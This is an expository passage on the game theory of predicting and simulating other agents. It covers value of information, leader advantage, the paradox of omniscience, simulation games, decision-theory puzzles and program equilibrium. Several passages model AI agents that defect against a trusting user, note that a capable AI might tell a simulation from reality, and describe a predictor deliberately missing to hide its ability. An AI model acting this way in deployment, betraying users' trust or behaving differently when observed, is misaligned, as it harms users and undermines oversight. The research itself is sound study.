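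The engineer Ronald Howard gave an early example with a human opponent in a 1966 paper, which Howard and Matheson (1984) reprint in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*. A company bidding for a contract is unsure what the work will cost and what its rivals' lowest bid will be. Suppose the cost is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $1 million, and the lowest rival bid anything from $0 to $2 million. The company's best bid is then $1.25 million, which gives an expected profit of about $281,000.

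Howard asked what the company should pay a clairvoyant to reveal either its own cost or the lowest rival bid. Knowing its own cost would be worth about $10,000. Knowing the lowest rival bid would be worth 27 times as much, about $281,000, and would double the expected profit, because the company could bid just under its rivals when the contract was worth winning and otherwise stay out. Knowing only its own cost would help it avoid some unprofitable contracts, but it still wouldn't know how low to bid to win the profitable ones.

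The price of perfect information is also an upper limit on what the company should pay for market research or any other imperfect source. Howard assumed that the rivals' lowest bid did not depend on the company's own bid. He did not consider what the rivals would do if they knew about the clairvoyant.

### When a prediction is worth nothing

A prediction has no value to an agent whose own-action preference is at least as large as its stake, whether it wants to match or to differ, because its favourite action is then never worse than the other one. With m = 3 and d = 4, for example, playing A earns 7 if the other agent plays A and 4 if it plays B, while playing B earns 0 and 3 in those two cases.

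With more than two actions, an agent can ignore predictions if its favourite action is better than its second favourite by at least the size of the stake. An agent that wants to match then gains nothing by giving up its favourite to match on another action, and one that wants to differ does no better by switching, even if the other agent chooses the same action.

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses diagrams of cause and effect to study what an AI system has an incentive to know. In one example, a university's program predicts applicants' grades. An applicant's high school affects the grade but gender doesn't, so the program gains nothing from knowing the gender, whatever the numbers in the model. In a matching game, the other agent's action does affect the payoff, so by the paper's proven criterion, information about that action could have value for some payoffs.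 Whether it has value for a particular agent depends on the sizes of m and d, which the diagram doesn't include.

A designer can therefore remove this incentive to predict by keeping the stake small. Suppose that d = 4 and the other agent plays A half the time. A prediction is worth 3 at a stake of 10, 1 at a stake of 6, and nothing at a stake of 4 or less. The drawback is that the agent then always plays A and matches only when the other agent does too. It still earns more when they match, which may give it a reason to influence the other agent.

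If the agent has no favourite action (d = 0), even a tiny stake makes a prediction worth something, unless the other agent always does the same thing. An agent that faces many choices will probably be close to indifferent in some of them, and there a small stake can decide what it does. But with two actions, a prediction is never worth more than half the stake, so an agent won't give up more than that to get one.

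### Matching and differing with many actions

Agents that want to match and agents that want to differ have equally good reasons to predict the other agent when there are two actions, but not when there are more. Suppose there are n actions, the agent has no favourite among them, and it earns 1 for success and 0 for failure. The results scale in proportion to the stake.

Without a prediction, an agent that wants to match does best by playing the other agent's most likely action. Its success rate is then the probability of that action. A perfect prediction raises the success rate to 1, so the agent gains 1 minus that probability.

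An agent that wants to differ plays the action the other is least likely to choose. It fails only if the other chooses that action, so predicting the other perfectly would raise its chance of success by only that action's probability.

If the other agent chooses among three actions with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a prediction is worth 0.5 to an agent that wants to match and 0.2 to one that wants to differ. If the other agent never takes a particular action, the agent that wants to differ can always play that action and gains nothing from a prediction.

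These two results follow directly from the definition, and both have published counterparts in other fields. *Quantitative Analysis of Information Leakage in Probabilistic and Nondeterministic Systems* (2011), a work on computer security, considers an attacker with one guess at a secret. The attacker's chance of success is the probability of the most likely secret, and one measure of a leak is how much it raises that chance. In *Weight of informativeness, state exclusion games and excludible information* (2019), a player has to name a value that is *not* the true one, and the player's chance of error without information is the smallest of the probabilities. *Operational interpretation of weight-based resource quantifiers in convex quantum resource theories* (2019) notes that ruling out a possibility is exactly the opposite of identifying the true one only when there are two possibilities.

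### Forecasts that are sometimes wrong

Suppose the other agent picks uniformly among n actions, and a forecast of its choice is correct with probability q, where q is at least 1/n, so the forecast is no worse than a random guess. Suppose also that when the forecast is wrong, each of the other n − 1 actions is equally likely to be the one the agent picked.

An agent that wants to match plays the forecast action and succeeds with probability q instead of 1/n. Its gain is

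q − 1/n = (nq − 1)/n.

An agent that wants to differ plays any other action. It fails only if the forecast was wrong and the other agent chose that very action, which has probability (1 − q)/(n − 1). Without a forecast it would fail with probability 1/n, so its gain is

1/n − (1 − q)/(n − 1) = (nq − 1)/(n(n − 1)).

With n possible actions, a forecast of the other agent's action raises the success rate n − 1 times as much for an agent that wants to match as for one that wants to differ. With ten actions and a forecast that is right half the time, the success rate rises by 40 percentage points (from 10 to 50 percent) for the agent that wants to match and by about 4.4 points (from 90 to 94.4 percent) for the agent that wants to differ.

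| Number of actions | Perfect forecast: matching | Perfect forecast: differing | Forecast right half the time: matching | Forecast right half the time: differing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.167 | 0.083 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.044 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.005 |

When there are many actions, agents that want to differ will therefore often do better without forecasting if it takes any time or effort. The exception is a forecast that is wrong more often than a random guess. If a forecast is always wrong, an agent that wants to differ can play the forecast action and never clash. With ten actions, the agent gains 0.1 from this, as much as from a perfect forecast, while an agent that wants to match gains only about 0.011 from ruling out one action.

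An own-action preference can make even a fairly good forecast useless. The earlier agent with m = 10 and d = 4, whose partner plays A half the time, might have a forecast that is right with probability q for either action. Following the forecast earns 10q + 2 on average, while always playing A earns 9, so the forecast is useful only if it is right more than 70 percent of the time. Below that accuracy, the agent does better to play A even when the forecast is B. The forecast is worth 1 at 80 percent accuracy and 3 at 100 percent.

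### Why the other agent's behaviour has to be fixed

Free information can't lower an agent's expected payoff if the other agent doesn't react. The agent can always ignore the information and do what it would have done anyway, which earns the same as before because the other agent's probabilities haven't changed. The agent uses the information only if doing so earns more.

I. J. Good proved a general version of this result in 1967. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, describes a neglected 1931 forerunner by Hosiasson, and Frank Ramsey had also anticipated the result in an unpublished note. Graves, in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extends it to evidence that leaves the agent uncertain, as an imperfect forecast does. However, Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, argue that the theorem may be false, and that looking first is rational only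 as a way to make one's act depend on the answer to a question.

Good's argument holds only if gathering information doesn't change the facts. That is true of checking a weather forecast, but predicting another agent may change what that agent does. If the two agents reason alike, their choices may also be related. In *Theory of Scene* (2026), language-model agents predicted similar agents accurately only when both had to choose the same target. When they had to choose different targets, their predictions were right only about 30 percent of the time, even after they had seen each other's past choices.

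*Value of information in noncooperative games* (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2014) points out that information can hurt a player when moving first is an advantage, because a player who sees the other's move has to respond to it. The paper contrasts this with a theorem by David Blackwell, which implies that adding noise to an observation can't help someone playing against nature.

Neyman (1991), in *The positive value of information*, objects that examples of harmful information compare equilibria of two different games, one in which the player has the information and one in which it doesn't. He treats both situations as parts of one larger game and proves that a player can't be worse off at equilibrium if its own information improves and everyone else's stays the same. In the usual examples, the other player also learns that it is being observed and can take advantage of this.

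## When one agent can predict and the other knows it

The value of prediction is calculated by assuming that the other agent behaves the same way whether or not anyone predicts it. But if an agent knows that another can predict its action, it can choose that action with the other's response in mind. With perfect prediction, the game becomes one in which the predicted agent moves first and the predictor sees that move before responding. Game theorists call the first mover the *leader*. A *leader advantage* is what an agent gains when the other agent knows its action and responds to it.

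*Games with espionage* (Solan and Yariv, 2004) studies games in which one player can pay to spy on the other's plans. Wang (2024), in *Strategically Acting on Information*, points out two opposing effects in that analysis. The spy benefits from knowing more, but the opponent knows about the spying and can gain a first-mover advantage by committing to a course of action. The payoffs determine which effect is larger.

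### Who gains from perfect prediction

Suppose the predictor's stake is larger than its own-action preference, so it either always matches or always differs. The predicted agent then gets a match every time or never, whichever action it takes. Its own stake adds the same amount to both actions and drops out of the choice. It plays A if

d + w(response to A) − w(response to B) > 0,

where w is the term introduced for *Chicken*, which measures how much an agent minds what the other one does. Without that term, the predicted agent simply plays its favourite action.

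The table shows average payoffs in the games described earlier, with the predictor's payoff first.

| Game | Mixed equilibrium, no prediction | Perfect prediction, known to both |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination | 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 1 |
| Anti-coordination | 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 1 |
| Matching pennies | 0, 0 | 1, −1 |
| Battle of the sexes | 1.5, 1.5 | 2, 3 |
| Both want to differ, both favour A | 1.5, 1.5 | 2, 3 |
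| *Chicken* | −0.1, −0.1 | −1, 1 |

Both agents gain from the prediction in pure coordination and anti-coordination, so neither has a reason to hide its choice. In matching pennies, only the predictor gains, because it learns the other agent's random choice. In the battle of the sexes, both gain, but the predicted agent gains more because it gets its favourite action and the predictor has to go along with it.

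In *Chicken*, the predictor loses because the predicted driver can make it swerve by going straight. If the predictor were going straight regardless, the predicted driver would do better by 4 to swerve. But a driver who goes straight is 6 better off when the other driver swerves, so going straight is better by 2 overall. The predictor then gets −1, although with the same ability it would get 0.8 on average against a driver who went straight only one time in ten.

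These comparisons would give different results if the agents had already settled on a pure equilibrium. Two drivers who both keep left gain nothing from prediction. In *Chicken*, a predictor that had been going straight while the other swerved loses 2, and one that had been swerving loses nothing. Kovařík and colleagues make the same point about mixed-motive games in general, and add that the mixed equilibrium in such games is generally worse for both players than either pure one. That is true of the battle of the sexes, but in this version of *Chicken* the mixed equilibrium gives a driver −0.1, which is better than the −1 from swerving while the other goes straight.

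### The paradox of omniscience

The political scientist Steven Brams calls the predictor's disadvantage the *paradox of omniscience*. In *The Paradox of Omniscience and the Theory of Moves*, he imagines a superior being who knows in advance what a person will choose, and a person who knows this. There are 78 different games in which two players have two actions each and rank the four outcomes without ties. In six of them, including *Chicken*, the person gets his best outcome and the superior being does not. In two others, the person gets his second-best outcome and the being gets something worse than its own second-best. Both would prefer another outcome in these two games, but the being's foresight rules it out.

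Brams's test compares how the two players rank the result, not whether the predictor would be better off without its ability. The battle of the sexes meets this test because the predicted agent gets its best outcome and the predictor gets its second best. The predictor still does better than it would in the mixed equilibrium.

Brams's solution, the *theory of moves*, changes the rules so that the players' first choices only set a starting point, from which they can take turns switching actions. The Macmillan Learning textbook chapter *Theory of Moves* explains that the theory is about what farsighted players can obtain through sequences of moves, and that it uses no mixed strategies. Suppose the battle of the sexes starts with both agents on agent 2's favourite action, B, where agent 1 earns 2 and agent 2 earns 3. Agent 1 can switch to A, which cuts both payoffs to 1. Agent 2 then does better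 by switching to A as well, and agent 1 ends up with 3, so the leader can't count on keeping its advantage.

In *Game theory and omniscience* (2023), the philosopher Jeff Jordan disagrees that this resolves the paradox. He argues that the paradox has no resolution in normal games, where each player chooses once. This seems right, because a driver who foresees that the other will go straight can still only choose between −1 and −10. Extra moves may help, but they make it a different game, so Jordan's argument doesn't show that Brams's analysis of the longer game is wrong.

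A predictor that cannot change the rules may still be able to hide its ability. Wang describes a model by Barrachina, Tauman and Urbano in which a competitor spies on a monopolist that may expand its capacity to keep the competitor out. More accurate spying helps the monopolist if both firms know how accurate it is, but helps the competitor if only the competitor knows.

To hide its ability, the predictor must sometimes guess wrong on purpose. In Wang's model, an opponent keeps playing until it thinks the predictor guesses right too often. Suppose the opponent quits when its estimate of the predictor's success rate exceeds one half, and it starts as if it had already seen one correct guess in four rounds. The predictor can win twice without exceeding the limit. It can then either win a third time, which ends the game, or alternate deliberate misses with wins for as long as it likes. Alternating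 is better if a payoff in the next round is worth more than about 62 percent of the same payoff now. Wang concedes that this opponent is mechanical and that a real one would probably notice the pattern.

### Predictions that are sometimes wrong

Brams and Kilgour (2017), in *Stabilizing Unstable Outcomes in Prediction Games*, work out how accurate a predictor must be to change what the other player does. The predicted player, Q, chooses row s₁ or s₂, and the predictor, P, chooses column t₁ or t₂. Q's payoff in row i and column j is aᵢⱼ. P's best reply to s₁ is t₁, and P's best reply to s₂ is t₂. P predicts Q's row correctly with probability p > 1/2, whichever row Q chooses, and always plays the best reply to the predicted row. Q knows p but not what P has predicted.

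If Q plays s₁, P plays t₁ with probability p and t₂ otherwise, so Q expects pa₁₁ + (1 − p)a₁₂. If Q plays s₂, it expects pa₂₂ + (1 − p)a₂₁. Collecting the terms in p shows that s₁ is at least as good as s₂ when

p[(a₂₁ − a₁₂) + (a₁₁ − a₂₂)] ≥ a₂₁ − a₁₂.

If both differences are positive, Q plays s₁ when p is above the threshold

(a₂₁ − a₁₂) / [(a₂₁ − a₁₂) + (a₁₁ − a₂₂)].

If both are negative, Q plays s₁ only when p is below the threshold. If they have opposite signs, Q plays the same row however accurate P is.

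Brams and Kilgour's main example is game 46 in Brams's list. Q's payoff comes first, and each payoff is the outcome's rank, with 4 the best.

| Game 46 | t₁ | t₂ |
|---|---|---|
| s₁ | 3, 4 | 2, 1 |
| s₂ | 4, 2 | 1, 3 |

As in matching pennies, there is no pure equilibrium, because one player always gains by switching. In the mixed equilibrium, each player earns 2.5 on average. The accuracy threshold is (4 − 2)/[(4 − 2) + (3 − 1)] = 1/2, so if P predicts even slightly better than chance, Q plays s₁. If P's accuracy is p, Q then earns 2 + p on average and P earns 1 + 3p. At 90 percent accuracy, Q earns 2.9 and P earns 3.7, so both gain from the prediction.

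The threshold depends on how much Q values each outcome as well as on the order. If Q's best outcome is worth 9 instead of 4, the threshold rises to 7/9, or about 78 percent, because Q has more to gain from playing s₂ when P wrongly expects s₁.

In the payoff formula, game 46 has the same stakes as a matching pennies game with Q as the evader, but Q also earns an extra amount, W = 2, when P plays t₁. For any positive W, the general threshold becomes (W − d)/(2W), where d is Q's preference for s₁ over s₂. The threshold doesn't depend on Q's stake, as with perfect prediction, because P is equally likely to be right whichever row Q plays. In ordinary matching pennies, W is zero and Q gains nothing from being predictable.

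Brams and Kilgour find eight games in which good predictions lead to an outcome that is not an equilibrium but is at least second best for both players. Five of them, including game 46, have no pure equilibrium (Class I). The other three (Class II) have one pure equilibrium, but both players prefer the outcome that good predictions produce. In the Class II games, Q earns 1 more from s₂ than from s₁ whatever P does, so d = −1, but Q also earns 2 more when P plays t₁ than when P plays t₂. The accuracy threshold is therefore 3/4. Above it, Q plays s₁, even though s₂ would earn Q more against any fixed choice by P.

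The result depends on P acting on every prediction. If P knew that Q was certain to play s₁, then any prediction of s₂ would have to be a mistake, and P would do better to ignore it and always play t₁. But Q would then switch to s₂. Brams and Kilgour allow for the possibility that only Q knows Q's payoffs, in which case P may be unable to work out that Q will play s₁.

Brams and Kilgour use a Class I game to explain the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, with the United States as the predictor. Several earlier analysts had treated the crisis as *Chicken*, in which Soviet leaders facing a perfect American predictor would have kept their missiles in Cuba. Brams and Kilgour argue that President Kennedy preferred a blockade if the Soviets withdrew the missiles and an air strike if they did not. Given those preferences, the Soviets would do better to withdraw if the United States could predict their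 choice accurately. The evidence for those preferences is largely what Kennedy and his advisers wrote and said, so the explanation depends on whether Brams and Kilgour interpret those statements correctly.

### Paying to simulate the other agent

If predicting lowers an agent's payoff, it may sometimes choose not to predict, and the other agent may gamble on that. In the model by Kovařík and colleagues, agent 1 can simulate agent 2 by giving up c from its payoff, and then plays the best response. Agent 2 knows about this option but cannot tell whether agent 1 has used it. Kovařík and colleagues warn that this setup may be hard to arrange with AI agents, since a capable one might distinguish a simulation from reality and its owner might supply fake source code.

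In the paper's main example, Alice has $100,000 and can let a company's AI manage it. If the AI cooperates, Alice and the company earn $25,000 each. If it defects, the company gains $150,000 and Alice loses her savings. Without simulation, she keeps the money in the bank. If she can simulate the AI for $7,000, there is also an equilibrium in which the company makes it defect 7 percent of the time. Alice simulates the AI five times in six and otherwise lets it manage her money without simulating it. She earns $16,250 on average and the company earns $25,000.

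In this equilibrium, simulation saves Alice $100,000 whenever the AI would have defected. The average saving is $7,000, exactly what simulation costs. If the average saving were higher, she would always simulate, and if it were lower, she never would. The same reasoning applies to any agent that simulates only some of the time, so the value of prediction to that agent must equal its cost, c.

If the price fell to $3,500, Alice would still simulate five times in six, because at that rate the company earns $25,000 on average whether its AI cooperates or defects. The company would let the AI defect 3.5 percent of the time, so that simulation was again worth exactly its price.

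The company gains from the simulation because it benefits from Alice's trust. In a *zero-sum* game, where one agent's gain is always the other's loss, the simulated agent can't gain. If the simulator could guarantee itself an average of v without simulation, it can still use the same strategy, so it won't accept less in equilibrium. The other agent therefore gets at most −v, minus any money the simulator spends on simulation.

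Matching pennies with payoffs of 1 and −1 shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the matcher is the simulator, c is less than 1, and the evader plays A with probability q. The matcher gets 1 − c by simulating. Without simulating, it gets on average 2q − 1 from playing A and 1 − 2q from playing B.

- If q = 1/2, the matcher averages 0 without simulating, so simulation is worth 1. That is more than c, so the matcher always simulates.
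- If q is above 1/2, the matcher plays A whenever it doesn't simulate. The evader then loses by playing A whether or not the matcher simulates, but it wins by playing B if the matcher doesn't. If there were any chance of no simulation, the evader would therefore always play B, which contradicts q being above 1/2.
- If q is below 1/2, the same argument applies with A and B exchanged.

The matcher therefore always simulates. Its average payoff rises from 0 to 1 − c, while the evader's falls from 0 to −1. If c is 0.2, the matcher gets 0.8. The value of prediction needn't equal c here, because the matcher never skips the simulation. The evader loses whichever action it picks, so q can be anything from c/2 to 1 − c/2.

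The change is even larger with more actions. Suppose a guesser gains 1 for naming the number the other player picked from 1 to 100, and loses 1 otherwise. The guesser averages −0.98 without simulation and gets 1 − c with it.

### When simulation hurts the simulator or both agents

Being able to simulate another agent can hurt the simulator, even when simulating is optional and free. Kovařík and colleagues show this with their Commitment Game. The simulator chooses the row, and its payoff is listed first.

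| Commitment Game | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| U | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| D | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

The column player earns 1 more from L than from R whatever the simulator does. Without simulation, it plays L and the simulator responds with D, so the simulator gets 2 and the column player gets 1. If the column player expects to be simulated, L still leads to D and earns it 1, but R leads to U and earns it 2. So it plays R, and the simulator gets only 1.

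The column player gives up its favourite action because it cares about the simulator's response, as Q does in the Class II games, and not because it has a stake in matching. The simulator would like the column player to believe that it won't simulate, but once the column player has chosen R, refusing to simulate doesn't restore the payoff of 2. The original equilibrium also remains if simulation is free, so the simulator is not certain to lose. If someone paid the simulator to simulate, it always would, and the original equilibrium would disappear.

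When simulation has a small positive cost c, the game has an equilibrium close to the bad one. The column player plays L with probability c/2, which makes simulation worth exactly its cost. The simulator simulates half the time and otherwise plays U. It earns 1 − c/2 on average, while the column player earns 2.

Both agents can lose if their cooperation depends on a secret. In another example from the same paper, agent 1 proposes to agent 2 a business that will earn each of them 100. Agent 2 then puts its share in an account protected by a four-letter password. If agent 1 guesses the password, it gets 200 and agent 2 gets −10. If it guesses wrong, it goes to jail, with a payoff of −999.

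There are 456,976 possible passwords, so without simulation agent 1 doesn't try to guess the password, and each agent earns 100. If agent 1 can easily simulate agent 2, it could learn the password and steal the money. Agent 2 foresees this and refuses to join the business, so neither earns the 100. Agent 2 is an evader when choosing the password, and the business only works if agent 1 cannot predict that choice.

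### Buying less than perfect information

An agent may be able to buy a chance of learning the other's action instead of paying a fixed price for certainty. *Simultaneous games with purchase of randomly supplied perfect information* models this with an "oracle" that either reveals the action correctly or stays silent, and is more likely to answer the more the agent pays. One example is a matching pennies game in which the evader pays the matcher 1 if both play A, 2 if both play B, and nothing if they differ.

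Without the oracle, each player plays A two thirds of the time and the matcher earns 2/3 on average. If the matcher knew the evader's action, it would average 4/3, so an answer is worth 2/3 to it. Suppose a payment of x buys an answer with probability √x. The matcher then pays 1/9 and gets an answer one time in three, because each additional cent would raise its expected winnings by less than a cent. The evader still plays A two thirds of the time, but it loses 8/9 on average instead of 2/3.

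If giving up x gets the matcher an answer with a higher probability, 2√x, the evader changes its behaviour too. The matcher gives up 1/16 and gets an answer half the time. The evader now plays B, the action with the larger possible loss, only one time in eight. This makes an answer worth less to the matcher, though the evader still loses 1 on average.

In Solan and Yariv's model, a spy can buy information that may be wrong. They find that in 2×2 games, apart from degenerate cases, the price determines whether the spy buys information but not how much. The spy also acts on the information as if it were certain, which gives some support to Brams and Kilgour's assumption that the predictor follows every prediction.

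Solan and Yariv also consider a firm that wants to enter an established firm's market. The established firm would like to threaten a price war, but would rather share the market once the newcomer enters. They find that the newcomer spies if and only if letting the established firm move first would change the payoffs. In an earlier version, Solan and Yariv (1998), *Games with Espionage*, cheap spying leads some established firms to fight and others to share the market.

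### Simulation that reveals only probabilities

A program can base its choice on *private randomness*, a random source that the other agent can't predict even if it has the source code. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) studies a simulator that can learn only the probabilities with which such a program acts. In the paper's rock-paper-scissors example, Bob submits a program that picks each action with probability 1/3. A simulator that can foresee the random choice wins every time, but one that can learn only the probabilities gets no useful information.

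Bob's random choice has to happen inside the program, where the simulator can't see its result. If he instead chooses at random among three programs that always play rock, always play paper or always play scissors, even the weaker simulation reveals what his program will do.

In matching pennies, the evader can submit a program that privately tosses a fair coin. Simulating the program tells the matcher only that the probability of A is 1/2, so both of the matcher's actions still earn 0 on average. The evader can therefore guarantee itself 0. The matcher can also guarantee itself 0 by tossing its own coin and not simulating. Before subtracting the simulation cost c, the two payoffs add up to zero, so if the matcher ever simulated, at least one player would end up with less than it could guarantee. The matcher therefore never simulates, and the payoffs stay at (0, 0) instead of changing to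 (1 − c, −1).

Private randomness also keeps the password in the joint business secret, because simulating the program no longer reveals which password it will pick. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues show that in some games where cooperation depends on privacy, both agents do better with this weaker simulation than with the stronger one.

But private randomness can also destroy trust. The 2024 paper uses a trust game in which Alice lends Bob $100,000. If his robot cooperates, each earns $20,000. If it defects, Bob takes all of Alice's money. Suppose Alice can simulate the robot for $2,000, and Bob submits one that always cooperates. He is then tempted to switch to one that defects 1 percent of the time, because Alice would still lend him the money after seeing those odds. He can continue until the robot cooperates only 83.3 percent of the time, where Alice expects to gain nothing by lending.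 She can't recover the cost of simulating, so she doesn't simulate, and in the only equilibrium she keeps her money.

Alice does better if she can also trust Bob partially. With partial trust, she gains $10,000 if his robot cooperates and loses $25,000 if it defects. Bob prefers her full trust and gets it only if his robot cooperates at least 88 percent of the time. At that rate Alice expects to earn about $5,900, which leaves her a profit after paying for the simulation.

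In a coordination game, simulation that reveals only probabilities helps less than perfect prediction does. The mixed equilibrium from the game without simulation remains, because an agent can still submit a program that tosses a private coin. The 2024 paper shows that when simulation takes few resources, it adds equilibria that are better for both players than the mixed one, but worse for the simulator than coordinating on its best outcome. An agent that wants to coordinate should therefore avoid the private randomness that an evader depends on.

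### Death in Damascus and a predictor that never changes its policy

In the philosophical puzzle *Death in Damascus*, a man learns that Death will come for him tomorrow. He can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. He is an evader with no favourite action, meaning that he wants to avoid Death but doesn't otherwise care which city he is in. Death has already decided where to wait, using a highly reliable prediction of where the man will go. Whichever city the man decides on, he then has reason to believe that Death is waiting there, so the other city looks better.

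Death always predicts where the man will be and goes there. A strategic predictor instead weighs the benefit of predicting against c, the payoff it gives up to simulate the other agent. In matching pennies with c below 1, a strategic matcher also always simulates, so the distinction doesn't matter. It matters in Alice's case, where the company lets its AI defect occasionally because she sometimes skips the simulation. If the company knew that she simulated every time, it would gain nothing from the AI's defections.

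Philosophers use predictors with fixed policies to test theories of rational choice. *Causal decision theory* recommends the action with the best expected consequences, treating a prediction already made as something the action can't change. *Evidential decision theory* also takes into account what choosing an action suggests about the prediction. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes an offer that makes followers of causal decision theory lose money.

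A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. The day before, the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not take. Her predictions are right 75 percent of the time. The box the buyer takes contains money only if the seller was wrong, so it is worth 0.25 × $3 = $0.75 on average. Buying a box therefore loses 25 cents on average, so evidential decision theory recommends buying nothing.

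A causal decision theorist, however, reasons that at least one box contains money, whether the seller predicted the first box, the second box or no purchase. The probabilities that the two boxes contain money therefore add up to at least 1, so one of them must be at least 1/2. That box seems worth at least $1.50, so the causal decision theorist buys it.

Predicting which box the buyer will take with 55 percent accuracy, rather than 75 percent, is enough for the seller if each full box contains $2.10. The buyer, a causal decision theorist, expects at least one box to be worth $1.05, but any box he takes is worth about 95 cents on average.

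Oesterheld and Conitzer also turn the expected loss into a certain one. Suppose that on Monday, after making her prediction, the seller offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for 20 cents. The buyer expects to lose 25 cents on Tuesday, so causal decision theory recommends paying. The buyer could have kept the 20 cents by refusing both offers.

One defence is that a causal decision theorist should be unpredictable. If the buyer tosses a private coin to choose a box, the seller is right only half the time, and the buyer gains 50 cents on average. But under causal decision theory, the buyer never has a reason to prefer the toss to simply choosing the better box, and may toss the coin only if the boxes seem equally good. The seller can also discourage the toss by emptying both boxes if she sees a coin. Oesterheld and Conitzer also point out that a deterministic program can't be unpredictable to a seller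 who knows its source code.

Supporters of causal decision theory could also change how the buyer handles uncertainty. The buyer could consider several sets of probabilities, including one in which the first box is probably empty and one in which the second is, and judge each choice by the set that is worst for it. This buyer would refuse both boxes. Oesterheld and Conitzer accept that this would avoid the loss and keep much of the theory, but they regard it as a substantial change.

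The online post *Dutch-Booking CDT* makes a related argument, using bets meant to guarantee a loss for causal decision theorists in general. A reply to the post raises another objection, that adding a bet can change which action is best, and so change what the agent's choice reveals about the prediction. The reply concludes that the argument works for cases like Death in Damascus but not for every case in which causal and evidential decision theory disagree. Oesterheld and Conitzer's offer is like Death in Damascus, since the buyer wants to take the box that the seller didn't predict.

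## When both agents try to predict each other

If both agents can predict, each agent's choice depends on its forecast of the other's choice, which depends on the other's forecast of the first agent's choice. One way out of this circle is to assume the reasoning stops somewhere. In *level-k reasoning*, a level-0 agent plays A without thinking about the other agent. A level-1 agent assumes it faces a level-0 agent and plays the best response, a level-2 agent assumes it faces a level-1 agent, and so on. People seldom seem to go beyond the first few levels, but a program could go much further.

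### How far ahead to think

The table shows what each level plays when neither agent has a favourite action.

| Level | Coordination | Anti-coordination | Matching pennies: matcher | Matching pennies: evader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | A | A | A |
| 1 | A | B | A | B |
| 2 | A | A | B | B |
| 3 | A | B | B | A |
| 4 | A | A | A | A |

In the coordination game, agents at every level play A, so they always match. Two level-3 agents each mistake the other for level 2, but they still predict each other's action correctly.

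In the anti-coordination game, the choices alternate between A and B with each level, so agents play different actions if they are one level apart and the same action if they are at the same level. Thinking further doesn't help if both agents do it. Two level-1 agents both play B, and if both notice the problem and go up a level, they both play A.

In matching pennies, the level-1 matcher expects A and plays A, while the level-1 evader expects A and plays B. The level-2 matcher expects the level-1 evader's B, and the level-2 evader expects the level-1 matcher's A, so both play B. By level 4 both are back at A, and the pattern repeats every four levels. An agent exactly one level ahead of its opponent always wins, because its assumption about the opponent is correct. An agent three levels ahead always loses, because in a four-level cycle that is the same as being one level behind. If the agents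 are at the same level, the matcher wins at even levels and the evader at odd ones. Reasoning further than the opponent therefore helps only if the agent knows where the opponent stops.

The results also depend on what a level-0 agent does. In the battle of the sexes, if a level-0 agent always plays A, agent 2 plays A, agent 1's favourite, at every level. But a level-0 agent might well play its own favourite. Two level-1 agents then each choose the other's favourite and earn nothing, while two level-0 agents earn 1 each. Under this assumption, agents at the same level never coordinate and agents one level apart always do, as in the anti-coordination game.

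### Whether both forecasts can be right

Suppose both agents' stakes outweigh their own-action preferences, and each plays the best response to a definite forecast. Each agent then gets the outcome it wants, whether a match or a difference, exactly when its forecast is right. If both want to match or both want to differ, their forecasts are either both right or both wrong. In matching pennies, one agent wants to match and the other wants to differ, so exactly one forecast is right. Two deterministic agents therefore can't both predict each other correctly in that game, however much computing power they have.

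*Diagonalization*, an online essay by habryka (2025), makes the broader claim that if one agent can predict another perfectly, the other can't predict it perfectly in return, because mutual prediction would never end. This is right for adversaries, the essay's subject, but not for agents in general. For example, two agents that always play A can easily predict each other.

### Programs that simulate each other

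If the agents are programs that can read each other's source code, they don't have to guess each other's level. Each could run the other to find out what it does. Suppose two programs in the coordination game are both written to do this and copy the result. Program 1 runs program 2, which runs program 1, which runs program 2 again, and so on without end, so neither ever plays an action.

In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) stops this loop by giving each program a small probability ε of acting without simulating the other. Otherwise, the program simulates the other and responds to what it does. Each simulated program may also act without simulating, so the chain eventually ends. If both programs use the same ε, the chain has (1 − ε)/ε simulations on average, which is 19 when ε is 5 percent and 99 when it is 1 percent.

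Oesterheld's main example is the *prisoner's dilemma*. In a version he describes in an interview with Filan (2026), *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, each player can either add 1 to its own payoff (defect) or add 3 to the other's (cooperate). In the ordinary game, defecting earns a player 1 more whatever the other does, so the matching stake is zero and neither player gains from predicting the other. But a player can benefit from being predicted. Suppose a program cooperates with probability ε and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its action. Against it, a program that always defects earns 1 + 3ε on average, while one that always cooperates earns 3. Cooperating is better as long as ε is below 2/3, and two programs of this kind always cooperate with each other.

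In earlier proposals, a program cooperated only if the other program's code was identical to its own. Oesterheld tells Filan that an extra space in one of the programs is enough to break this arrangement. A program that simulates the other one responds to what it does, so differences in how their code is written don't matter.

In the coordination game, copying works if the programs play the same action when they don't simulate. If that action is A, every chain of simulations ends in A, each program in the chain copies it, and the two always match. Now suppose that program 1 plays A when it doesn't simulate and program 2 plays B. If they play A with probabilities p and q, then

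p = ε + (1 − ε)q and q = (1 − ε)p,

which gives p = 1/(2 − ε) and q = (1 − ε)/(2 − ε). Both are close to 1/2 when ε is small. The programs draw their random numbers separately, so they match only about half the time and could do as well by tossing coins. Both would do better if program 2 stopped simulating and always played B, because program 1 would then match it with probability 1 − ε.

Agents that want to differ need to start from different actions. If each program plays the opposite of what it sees in the simulation, they always differ when one starts from A and the other from B, but only about half the time when both start from A.

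In matching pennies, let both programs play A when they don't simulate. The matcher otherwise copies the evader's simulated action, and the evader does the opposite of the matcher's. If p and q are now the probabilities that the matcher and the evader play A, then

p = ε + (1 − ε)q and q = ε + (1 − ε)(1 − p).

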